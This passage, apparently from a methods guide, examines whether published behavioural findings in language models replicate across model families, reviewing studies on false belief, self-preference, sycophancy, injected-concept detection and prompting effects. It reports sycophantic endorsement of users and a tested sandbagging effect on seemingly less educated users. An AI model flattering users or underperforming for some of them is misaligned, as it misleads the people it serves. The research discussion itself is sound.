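All these calculations assume that each family has the same number of models and that the team already knows the variances. When families differ in size, simulation is safer. The team generates artificial datasets from the pilot estimates, runs the planned analysis on each one, and counts how often it finds the effect. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) tested both approaches on a word-recognition experiment. By a standard formula, 40 participants would need 83 words for adequate power, but simulations from the real data showed that this was too few. They also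 note that when a study has too few participants, sometimes no number of words is enough. Similarly, a study with too few model families can lack power however many prompts it uses.

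## Which findings have held across families?

Researchers who say a finding "held" in other models may mean any of three things. The least demanding is that most of the models show an effect in the same direction. With few models, this can easily happen by luck. If each model were equally likely to show an effect in either direction, five unrelated models would all show the same direction one time in 16.

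A clear average is harder to achieve, because the interval around the mean effect has to exclude zero even when it accounts for variation between models or, better still, between families. An effect can have a consistent direction without meeting this standard. In the invented example, the phrase "most people agree" increased yes answers in all 12 models, but the average over four families had an interval from −7 to 25, which includes zero. An average can also be clear when the direction varies between models. Temkit's 12 models shifted towards "no" on average after a run of earlier judgements, but about one new model in six would probably shift the other way.

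The strictest standard is that an effect has a similar size in every model, so that results from the tested models usefully predict the result for an untested one.

### Many Labs 2 on four models

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2 on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They were testing whether models could predict which findings would replicate in people, but their results also show how far the four models agree. They collected 1,000 answers for each set-up, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5.

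At temperature 1, six of the studies gave an estimate in all four models. A positive number in the table means the effect ran in the same direction as in the original human study. The numbers are effect sizes (d), except in the discount study, where they are odds ratios and 1 means no effect. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Original finding in people | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
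|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful side effect seems more intentional than a helpful one | 10.39 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 3.04 |
| A parent with extreme traits is the likelier choice both to get custody and to lose it | −15.73* | −0.84 | −0.16 | −4.66 |
| An expensive scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat | −8.69 | −0.45 | −1.16 | 0.10 |
| An unprepared student seems likelier to be called on in class | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.06* | −0.92 |
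| A fixed discount is worth a trip for a cheap item more than for an expensive one | 0.92* | 1.00* | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.10 | −0.01* | 0.01* | 0.04* |

Only the side-effect study gave a significant result in the same direction in all four models. The custody effect was negative in all four, which matches the Many Labs 2 replication in people rather than the original study. The gift effect reversed in three models. GPT-3.5 had shown it strongly in the expected direction, and GPT-4o showed it almost as strongly in the opposite direction. Both models are from OpenAI, so knowing the developer would not have helped predict the direction.

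The side-effect result has the same direction in all four models, but its average is not clearly different from zero. The four values of d have a mean of 3.96 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so t(3) is 1.80 and p is 0.17. This is almost the same result as in the invented example, and again it is due to one very large value. Some of the spread comes from using d, which is inflated when answers hardly vary, as with GPT-4o. At temperature 0.5, GPT-4o's d for this study was 21.55, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. The difference in points on the answer scale would be a fairer measure of effect size.

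Changing the temperature can reverse the sign of the weaker effects. In the study of the unprepared student, GPT-4o's effect went from 0.18 at temperature 0.5 to −0.17 at temperature 1, while Llama's went from −0.21 to 0.17. All four results were significant. A list of which models show such an effect therefore means little without the temperature.

GPT-4o received all the questions of a study at once, while the three open models received them one at a time because they were worse at following instructions. This difference in protocol may explain some of the contrast between GPT-4o and the others.

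### False beliefs in 41 models

In the false-belief study, about John and the book that somebody moves, Trott and colleagues tested for a single effect in a much larger panel of 41 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

Only 14 of the 41 models showed the effect individually after a correction for multiple tests. An analysis of all 41 together, which let the effect vary between models, found a clear average effect. When John had seen the move, the log odds of the old location against the new one were lower by 1.5 (standard error 0.37), which means the odds fell by a factor of about 4.5.

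The size of the effect may vary widely between models. The standard error of an average over 41 models is at least the standard deviation between models divided by √41, so the standard deviation here is at most 2.4. It could still be larger than the average effect. Accuracy did vary between models. The average model was right on 56.4% of passages, where guessing gives 50%, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, were right on about 74.5%.

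The researchers also used a hosted service to run seven larger models, including two versions of Mixtral, which belongs to a sixth family. All seven were sensitive to John's knowledge, with accuracies between 57.8% and 73.4%.

The most uniform result is that predicting text was not enough to produce the human effect in any model tested. The 613 human participants were right 82.7% of the time, and the effect of John's knowledge was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. For all 41 models and the seven larger ones, what John knew still helped to predict the human answers after the analysis had taken the model's probabilities into account. None of those models was a leading closed system, though, and Trott and colleagues accept that such systems might do better.

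The larger panel also helped clarify a result that the original study had left unexplained. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the only model in that study, favoured the old location more when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints that the belief is false. In the new panel, the average model showed the same bias, with a coefficient of 1.6 and a standard error of 0.43, though individual models ranged from 1.5 in the opposite direction to 11.7 in the expected one. The bias in text-davinci-002 had led to a prediction that people would show it too. When the researchers went back to the human data, they found that people did, with a coefficient of 1.02, which ranked almost exactly in the middle of the models' coefficients.

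### Does size predict accuracy?

To see why some models did better than others, Trott and colleagues also regressed accuracy on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and whether the model was instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters was a significant predictor. A tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 more points of accuracy (standard error 2), and the three predictors together explained 44% of the variance.

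This regression treats 41 models as independent, but 21 are instruction-tuned and the other 20 are base models, mostly from the same releases. A base model and its tuned version have the same size, so including both adds little information about how accuracy varies with size. If the unexplained part of accuracy correlates at 0.9 within such pairs, the design effect is about 1.9, which raises the standard error from 2 points to 2.8 and lowers t from 4 to 2.9. The association with size would still be statistically significant.

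The models clustered strongly by family when the researchers mapped them by how similar their answers were, but the regression has no term for family. Its estimate of the effect of size may therefore include the effects of other differences between families, such as the quality of the training text. Some results suggest that family matters a good deal. OLMo 2 13B did better than OLMo 2 32B, and slightly better than Llama 3 70B, which is more than five times its size.

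A better test would estimate the slope within each family and then compare the slopes. The panel has only one size of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, so all the evidence would have to come from Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. Three positive slopes would be decent evidence for an effect of size, but a p-value below 0.001 overstates that evidence because it treats the 41 models as independent. The seven larger models fit the same pattern, but four of them are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

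The regression supports the claim that the larger models in this panel tended to be more accurate, but it does not show that making a model larger would improve its accuracy in most families.

### Preference for an assigned name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a larger and more consistent effect. The researchers gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of 16 words, half pleasant ("love", "peace") and half unpleasant ("war", "agony"). The model had to write one of the two names after each word. The score is the share of words it paired in its own favour, either its own name with a pleasant word or the rival's with an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would score 50%.

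GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% when tested on their public websites. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, with three times as many runs, the preference disappeared and the scores fell to 51% and 53%.

The likely reason is the system prompt, which on the website begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Without that line, GPT-4o often failed to identify itself correctly, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered Claude 2.0. Adding one sentence with its real name restored the preference. When the researchers gave it a false name instead, GPT-4o assigned nearly all the pleasant words to the rival.

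They later repeated this experiment on four open-weight models, one American (Llama), two Chinese (Qwen and DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). The table gives the share of words that each model paired in favour of its real name.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told the rival's name | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94% | 0% | 94 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91% | 0% | 91 |
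| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 99% | 56% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 90% | 12% | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 64% | 6% | 58 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 99% | 32% | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91% | 39% | 52 |

The effect of the assigned name is positive in all six families. Averaging the two GPT-4o rows and the two Gemini rows gives one number per family. The mean effect is 61 points, with a 95% interval from 41 to 81. The prediction interval for a seventh family starts at about 8 points, so it also excludes zero, which is unusual with so few families. That lower limit is rough because the calculation treats the six families as unrelated and assumes their effects follow a bell curve.

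The sizes vary more, from 35 points in DeepSeek to about 92 in GPT-4o, and they are not strictly comparable because the rivals differ. Standardised effect sizes again exaggerate the contrast. With their real names, Llama's d was 0.30 and Qwen's was 5.35, while GPT-4o's was −37.5 when it had Gemini's name. The d for the difference between the two identities ranged from 1.0 to 2.1 in the four open models.

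Testing each model under both names also separates the effect of the assigned name from a general preference for one brand. Averaged over the two conditions, both Llama and Qwen paired words in favour of Qwen 65% of the time. Llama's score of 64% under its own name therefore looks weak mainly because both models lean towards Qwen. A study that tested each model only under its real name might have concluded that self-preference is nearly absent in the Llama family.

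The meaning of the effect is less certain, because a model told that it is ChatGPT may only be playing a role. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out with further tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect, but this is fairly weak evidence against role-playing, since a model can fail to follow an instruction for many reasons. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the other name, so the mere mention of a name is unlikely to be responsible. Both models also preferred "me" to "them" without a system prompt, which is harder to explain as role-playing.

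The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each with some connection to one model or its rival. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests (all 12 for GPT-4o and 8 of 12 for Gemini), usually by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The word-association effect has held in six families, and there is evidence for the effect on decisions in two.

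### Agreement with users in eleven models

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, often compares models with people, whereas the self-preference experiment compares two conditions in the same model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They measured the share of replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done, counting only replies that took a clear position either way.

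The first of the study's three sets of material had 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from Reddit or a professional columnist. The human replies endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 47% higher on average. The 47% is probably in percentage points, because the paper's figure labels each model with its difference from 39%. That would mean the average model endorsed the user in about 86% of its clear replies.

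If the paper means that the models' average rate was 47 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, that average is 86%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, at most two of the 11 models can then be at or below the human rate. Even if the models' rates were as uneven as possible, their average would be more than four standard errors above 39%. On this reading, the finding has a consistent direction and a clear average across models, though three of the 11 are Llamas and two each come from OpenAI and Mistral. If the paper means that the rate was 47% higher in relative terms, the average is only about 57%, and as many as seven models could be at or below the human rate.

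The second set is less convincing than it looks. It consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for humans. But the human rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a second group of people would surely have sided with some of the posters. The models had only two possible answers, so a model that answered at random would have sided with the poster 50% of the time. To separate sycophancy from poor judgement, the researchers would also need to test how often the models blame posters whom the top comment supported.

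The third set contains more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions. The average endorsement rate was 47%, but there is no human rate for comparison.

The study doesn't reliably show how much sycophancy differs between models. Many replies took no explicit position, and the median model had only 885 usable replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so two models' rates can be based on largely different requests. Cheng and colleagues found that models' rates were still well above people's when neutral replies were counted in other ways. This supports the finding that models are more sycophantic than people, but it doesn't make the rates of individual models comparable.

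### Detecting injected concepts

The evidence is hardest to combine when each team changes the protocol. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can notice a change to its own internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To make a vector that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations while a Claude model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

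A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before it had mentioned the word. The last condition matters because a model that has started writing about bread could work out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Other Claude models did worse, and none of the base models distinguished real injections from control trials.

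Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same protocol on open-weight models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent replication. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the protocol more in *Latent Introspection*. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier turn of the conversation, removed it before asking the question, and measured the probability of "yes" directly.

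| Model | When the vector is present | What counts as detection | With injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | During the question and the answer | The written answer reports an injection and names the concept | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection | During the question and the answer | The written answer reports an injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stronger injection | During the question and the answer | The written answer reports an injection | About 39% | 0% |
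| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | During an earlier turn | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with an explanatory document | During an earlier turn | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |

These rates are not comparable, so the two figures near 40% do not show that the open models are twice as good as Claude. The figure most comparable to Claude's 20% is Gemma's 4.6%, the share of trials with the weaker injection in which it both reported an injection and named the concept. Removing the vector before the question makes the task harder in one way, because the model has to rely on traces of the earlier turn. Reading the probability makes success easier to detect, because a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% would not be noticeable in a few hundred written answers.

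Even within one protocol, the results depend on the prompt. Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3-235B. Three prompts produced moderate detection and no false alarms in either model. A prompt that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Another, which only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, produced fewer detections and more false alarms in both.

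The contrast was much sharper with the document in the last row of the table. It explains how a model could in principle access its earlier internal states, and it includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the document had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B from the one it had in Qwen-32B. An injection made Llama about 50 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" without the document, but about 24 points less likely with it. A team that ran only the plain prompt would have concluded that Llama can detect injections and Qwen-32B cannot, and a team that always included the document would have concluded the reverse.

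Detection rates have exceeded false-alarm rates in post-trained Claude, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, with at least one suitable prompt for each. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the difference was about 10 percentage points after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction is consistent across families only if researchers may choose the prompt for each model. An average across families would mean little, because each study defines detection differently.

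Researchers also disagree about what the models detect. An injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Macar and colleagues describe a test by Godet in which Mistral-22B shifted towards "yes" about as much on absurd control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injection. Lindsey found no such shift in Claude Opus 4.1. In Qwen-32B, answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 points, but answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points. The largest shift on the injection question was 39 points, so general uncertainty could explain part of that shift.

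Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also discuss work by Singh and others, who found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the text they had read. If that is right, models across families can notice that something is unusual, but do not necessarily know that the change was internal.

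## Which findings have turned out to belong to one family or a few?

Researchers often report that an effect appears in one company's models but not in another's. Very few of these reports show that the effect is specific to a model family. They usually rely on a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another, which can easily happen even when the two models are identical.

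### Significant in one model but not in another

Suppose a team tests whether "most people agree" makes a Llama model and a Qwen model answer yes more often, and runs 300 trials per condition on each. If roughly half the answers are yes, the estimated effect for each model has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points.

| | Effect in points | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model | 10 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
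| Qwen model | 5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Difference | 5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Only the third row tests whether the phrase's effect differs between Llama and Qwen, and it gives no good evidence of a difference. Without that row, the team might conclude from the first two that the phrase works on Llama but not on Qwen.

An effect that all models share can easily look specific to some of them. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the same effect in each of two models, it will detect the effect in only one of them 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With ten such models, at least one will seem to lack the effect in about nine studies out of ten.

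A significant difference between two models doesn't show that their families differ, because models from the same developer can also differ, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did on the gift effect. To attribute an effect to a family, a study must show that several members share it and that they resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families.

The test must also have been able to detect the effect in the models that didn't show it. A model that misreads the prompt or refuses to answer will show no effect, even if it has the tendency being tested. A very low starting rate can hide an effect too. A phrase that multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.5 raises the rate from 50% to 60% in one model but only from 2% to 3% in another, so the second model seems almost unaffected when the change is measured in percentage points.

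Ideally, researchers then confirm the finding on a second set of different models, since comparing many models on many tasks will produce some differences by chance.

### Prompting techniques on six models

In an early attempt to reproduce published effects on several models, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff reran five prompting effects in June 2024 (*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, 2024). Four were techniques for improving accuracy: adding "Let's think step by step", giving the model an expert role, adding an emotional cue such as "This is very important to my career", and repeating the question, which is called Re-Reading. The fifth effect was sandbagging, in which a model supposedly gives worse answers to users who seem poorly educated.

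The panel consisted of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model answered 750 questions that the researchers had checked by hand, 150 from each of five benchmarks. Averaged over the panel, the first three techniques and the sandbagging prompts changed accuracy by about one point at most. Re-Reading significantly improved accuracy in both Llama 3 models but in none of the other four. The largest gain among those four was 2 points, in Claude 3 Opus (p = 0.26).

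Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that Re-Reading seems to replicate only for the Llama 3 models, but they did not test whether those models differ from the rest. In a rough check using their published statistics, the results for the smaller and larger Llama correspond to z values of 3.6 and 4.4, against 1.1 for Claude. If the standard errors are about equal, the difference from Claude has a z of 1.8 (p = 0.08) for the smaller Llama and 2.3 (p = 0.02) for the larger one. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that Re-Reading helps Llama.

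It is also doubtful that the gap reflects a difference between model families. The original study of Re-Reading reported similar average gains in two GPT models (2.7 points) and two Llama 2 models (2.5 points). GPT-3.5 was in both studies, and the rerun found no significant gain in it. But if GPT-3.5 answers about 70% of questions correctly, a 750-question test has only about a one in five chance of detecting a 2.7-point gain. The stronger closed models may have had little room to improve, since Vaugrante and colleagues found nearly perfect scores on some of the material.

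Some of the other failed replications probably depend on a model's generation. An earlier study of 17 models reported an average improvement of about 36% from "Let's think step by step", but the rerun found none. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that newer models already reason this way without the instruction. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without it and 931 with it, but its accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who compared one company's older model with another company's newer one could easily mistake a difference between generations for a difference between families.

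The original study of emotional cues reported a relative improvement of 115%, but that figure came from picking the best of 11 cues. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all the cues and calculated an improvement of 4.4% on the same tasks. The original effect was therefore small even in the models that first showed it.

### Political language in answers about border communities

A stronger candidate for an effect confined to one or a few model families comes from *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026). They studied how models describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Dai, who are related to Tai-speaking peoples in Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each answered 11 open questions about each people in both English and Chinese, for a total of 396 answers.

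The researchers read the answers that did worst at representing ties across the border and sorted their faults into five patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled all the answers. In one pattern, political substitution, an answer replaces cultural content with official language about minority policy, often without answering the question. For example, when asked whether a person can be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, DeepSeek answered in Chinese that all ethnic groups are equal members of the Chinese national family. It referred to the leadership of the Communist Party and did not address dual identity.

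Political substitution appeared in 14 of DeepSeek's 198 answers, spread over eight of the nine communities, and in none of GPT-5.1's 198. If each answer counts as a separate observation, an exact test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.0001. Failed prompts probably don't explain the zero, because GPT-5.1 answered the questions and showed some of the other patterns, such as sometimes reducing identity to an official registration category. GPT-5.1's true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

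However, the researchers had derived the five patterns from these same answers, and a category formed largely from DeepSeek's answers would naturally fit DeepSeek best. They also report checking Claude's overall scores against human annotators, but not the pattern labels. This made a second panel important, and Sun and colleagues ran one with Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political substitution appeared in nine of 591 answers, all from Qwen.

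The second panel also changed the claim. The first panel had only one model from each developer, so its result was about DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, although the paper discusses it under the heading of model family. After the second panel, Sun and colleagues describe an association with models of Chinese origin, which is a broader category than a family because it includes models from separate developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

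Only two models support the broader claim. The second panel tested it once, with one Chinese model and two American ones. If exactly one of the three showed the pattern and each was equally likely to, it would be the Chinese model a third of the time. Across both panels, two of the five models showed the pattern, and the probability that those two would be the Chinese models by chance is one in ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that five models are a small sample for deciding which patterns are general and which are specific to particular models.

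The study included only one DeepSeek model and one Qwen model, so neither panel tested whether the pattern belongs to either family. Related models can differ a good deal, as DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 did in the One-Word Census. A better test of the broader claim would add models from several other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, with more than one release from each.

Other results in the same study held in every model. In all five models, questions in Chinese produced more of the five patterns than questions in English. The rate ranged from 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers to 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers. Knowing the facts did not seem to help in either panel, since models that correctly answered a direct yes-or-no question about a tie across the border did not write significantly better open answers about it. The evidence for these two results is stronger than the evidence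 for a Chinese pattern because it comes from every model tested.

### Do models from one family behave alike?

A claim about a family makes most sense if its members behave more like each other than like other models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models from five families in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, so their results can be used to check this. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh information in favour of a conclusion one already wants to reach.

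Pate and colleagues repeated four American political experiments, with 73 conditions in all, on one reasoning and one non-reasoning model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. No model followed the human results closely. In one of the experiments, participants read about a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some expected to have to justify their party loyalty afterwards, which tends to push people towards their party's position. Others expected to have to justify their opinion, which is meant to make them more careful.

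The researchers compared pairs of models using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is 1 if both models rank the conditions in the same order from least to most support, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the values for opinions. The averages are calculated from the published correlations, and a dash means at least one model in the pair gave too few answers.

| Topic of the experiment | OpenAI pair | Mistral pair | Qwen pair | Average of cross-family pairs | Most similar pair |
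|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.45 | GPT-4o mini and Mistral 8x7B, 0.81 |
| Fracking and nanotubes | 0.28 | – | 0.59 | 0.48 | GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 |
| Oil drilling and immigration | −0.15 | – | – | 0.06 | GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 |
| Taxes and education | 0.52 | – | – | 0.50 | o3-mini and Mistral Small 4, 0.73 |

In all four experiments, the two most similar models came from different families. Most possible pairs cross families, so this would happen in all four about half the time even if family made no difference. Average agreement is a fairer comparison, and by that measure pairs from the same family agreed clearly more than other pairs only on the energy law. In the other three experiments, they agreed no more or barely more.

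Pate and colleagues report consistent agreement only for the Mistral pair. Besides the correlation of 0.71, the two Mistral models agreed on the direction of the change in opinion in 86% of the conditions about the energy law. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, they agreed 75% of the time about which side had the stronger arguments. But the researchers could compare the Mistral models in only these two experiments. They could compare the OpenAI models in all four, so that pair had more chances to disagree, and its correlation on the energy law was slightly higher than Mistral's.

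The Qwen pair was also fairly consistent, with values between 0.57 and 0.71 on the four available measures. The Google pair could be compared on only one measure, where its models agreed in 15% of conditions. The Anthropic pair could not be compared on any measure, because Claude Haiku 4.5 left too many questions unanswered in every experiment. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence that Mistral models are unusually uniform.

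Missing answers did not group by model family either. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer mainly when the prompt said it would have to justify its party loyalty, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed mainly when the prompt gave no motivation. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, six models from four families left many answers blank in the control conditions, which gave them no arguments to consider. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Haiku to explain its reasoning before giving a number, it answered often enough to be included in the analysis of the energy experiment, so the answer format had caused at least some of its missing answers.

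These results count against treating a family as a natural unit, but the study's design may make families look less uniform than they are. Every pair within a family combines a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, and the two Mistral models are also more than two years apart. Sampling noise lowers the correlations as well. Each average came from only about 44 to 58 runs, and if a model barely reacts to the conditions, their order is mostly chance and might change in a second set of runs. The study does show that researchers cannot rely on the developer's name to predict how a model will respond when its training or generation differs.

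### Sixteen questions from behavioural economics

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of models better suited to separating the effects of family from those of generation and size. It includes three models from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

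Bini and colleagues used 16 classic questions, six about preferences, including aversion to losses and to unknown probabilities, and ten about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy and the neglect of sample size. One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count that combination as human-like and the certain option in both as rational.

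Each model answered every question 100 times at temperature 0.5. The table gives the estimated differences in the share of rational answers, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Preference questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against GPT | −12.6 (8.3) | −10.0 (8.4) |
| Gemini against GPT | −22.9 (6.5) | −8.0 (4.9) |
| Llama against GPT | +8.2 (15.0) | −25.0 (9.8) |
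| Large newer against older models | −23.1 (11.6) | +40.9 (12.5) |
| Large against smaller models | −33.1 (9.1) | +23.9 (9.0) |

Two of the family differences are statistically significant. Gemini models gave fewer rational answers than GPT models about preferences, and Llama models gave fewer about beliefs. But the regression compares each family only with GPT, so it does not test whether Gemini differs from Claude. The gap between those two families on preferences is only about 10 points.

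The results for the four largest models make the finding look even less likely to be specific to Gemini. Averaged over the six preference questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was rational 2% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 6%, compared with 39% for Llama 3 70B and 52% for GPT-4. The difference between the Gemini and Claude family averages must therefore come from the smaller and older models. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, gave mostly rational answers to three of the six questions, while Claude 3 Opus did so for none.

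The Llama result may reflect model size rather than family. The largest Llama in the panel has 70 billion parameters, while unofficial estimates put the largest models in the other families at around a trillion. The estimated gap between Llama and GPT on beliefs is 25 points, close to the 24-point gap between large and smaller models. Because the panel has no Llama as large as the largest models in the other families, its results cannot separate the effect of size from that of family.

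Models also varied a great deal within families. The older Gemini model gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the smaller new one to five, and the large new one to all ten, so an average for "Gemini" describes none of them well. The estimated effects of generation and size were larger than most of the differences between families. Newer and larger models gave rational answers more often on belief questions but less often on preference questions.

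Model size had a similar effect on a forecasting task in GPT, Claude and Gemini, the three families that could read charts. The models saw a plotted series of numbers and predicted the next values. The smaller models overestimated how long each movement would last, as people do. The larger ones were close to correct, but made the same error when forecasting further ahead.

The standard errors in the table account for the limited number of questions but not for the choice of models, so the estimates are more reliable for the models tested than for future Gemini or Llama models.

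On some questions, the four largest models did not differ. All of them avoided options with unknown probabilities in every run, as most people do, and none ever committed the gambler's fallacy. These are textbook problems, so they were probably in the models' training data.

### An effect in GPT-4o

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known finding about a single model. The study concerns cognitive consistency, people's tendency to bring their attitudes into line with what they have just done. The shift is usually stronger when people believe they acted freely.

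GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions not to base its answers on the essay. In the 900 runs of the main experiment, some prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, while others gave it a free choice but added that one kind would be more useful. The table shows how much the ratings after the Putin essays differed from those after the control essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

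| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose | Added by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 | +0.29 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 | −0.27 |

Lehr and colleagues tested the figures in the last column directly, and both were significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005). Claims about families often lack this kind of test. It shows that the two sets of prompts affected GPT-4o differently, but not whether other models would respond the same way.

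The interpretation is also disputed. A positive essay earlier in a conversation may make later text more positive. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the shift, but argue that this explanation does not predict a stronger shift after a free choice. They see the result as a functional analogue of a human sense of self.

Cummins and colleagues disagree in a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers dramatically, even without anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human pattern, and they present new data against the critics' explanation. The main experiment used only one political leader, so testing new topics and several wordings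 of the choice would be more informative than extra runs.

A rerun on another family would have to avoid the mistake in the Llama and Qwen example. Suppose choice adds half as much in a Claude model as in GPT-4o, and a team repeats all 900 runs. For the essay in favour of Putin, the team would find a significant effect of choice in Claude only about half the time, and would detect the difference between the two models less than a third of the time. In many such reruns, Claude would therefore appear to lack the effect, without good evidence that it differs from GPT-4o.

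To support a claim about the GPT family, the team would also have to test other OpenAI models and report how often each model refuses to praise Putin or to rate him.

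## Why do families differ?

Even if a study shows that several GPT models share an effect that Claude models lack, the cause could be anything OpenAI did differently from Anthropic, including the pretraining text, the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the post-training and any hidden instructions in the product.

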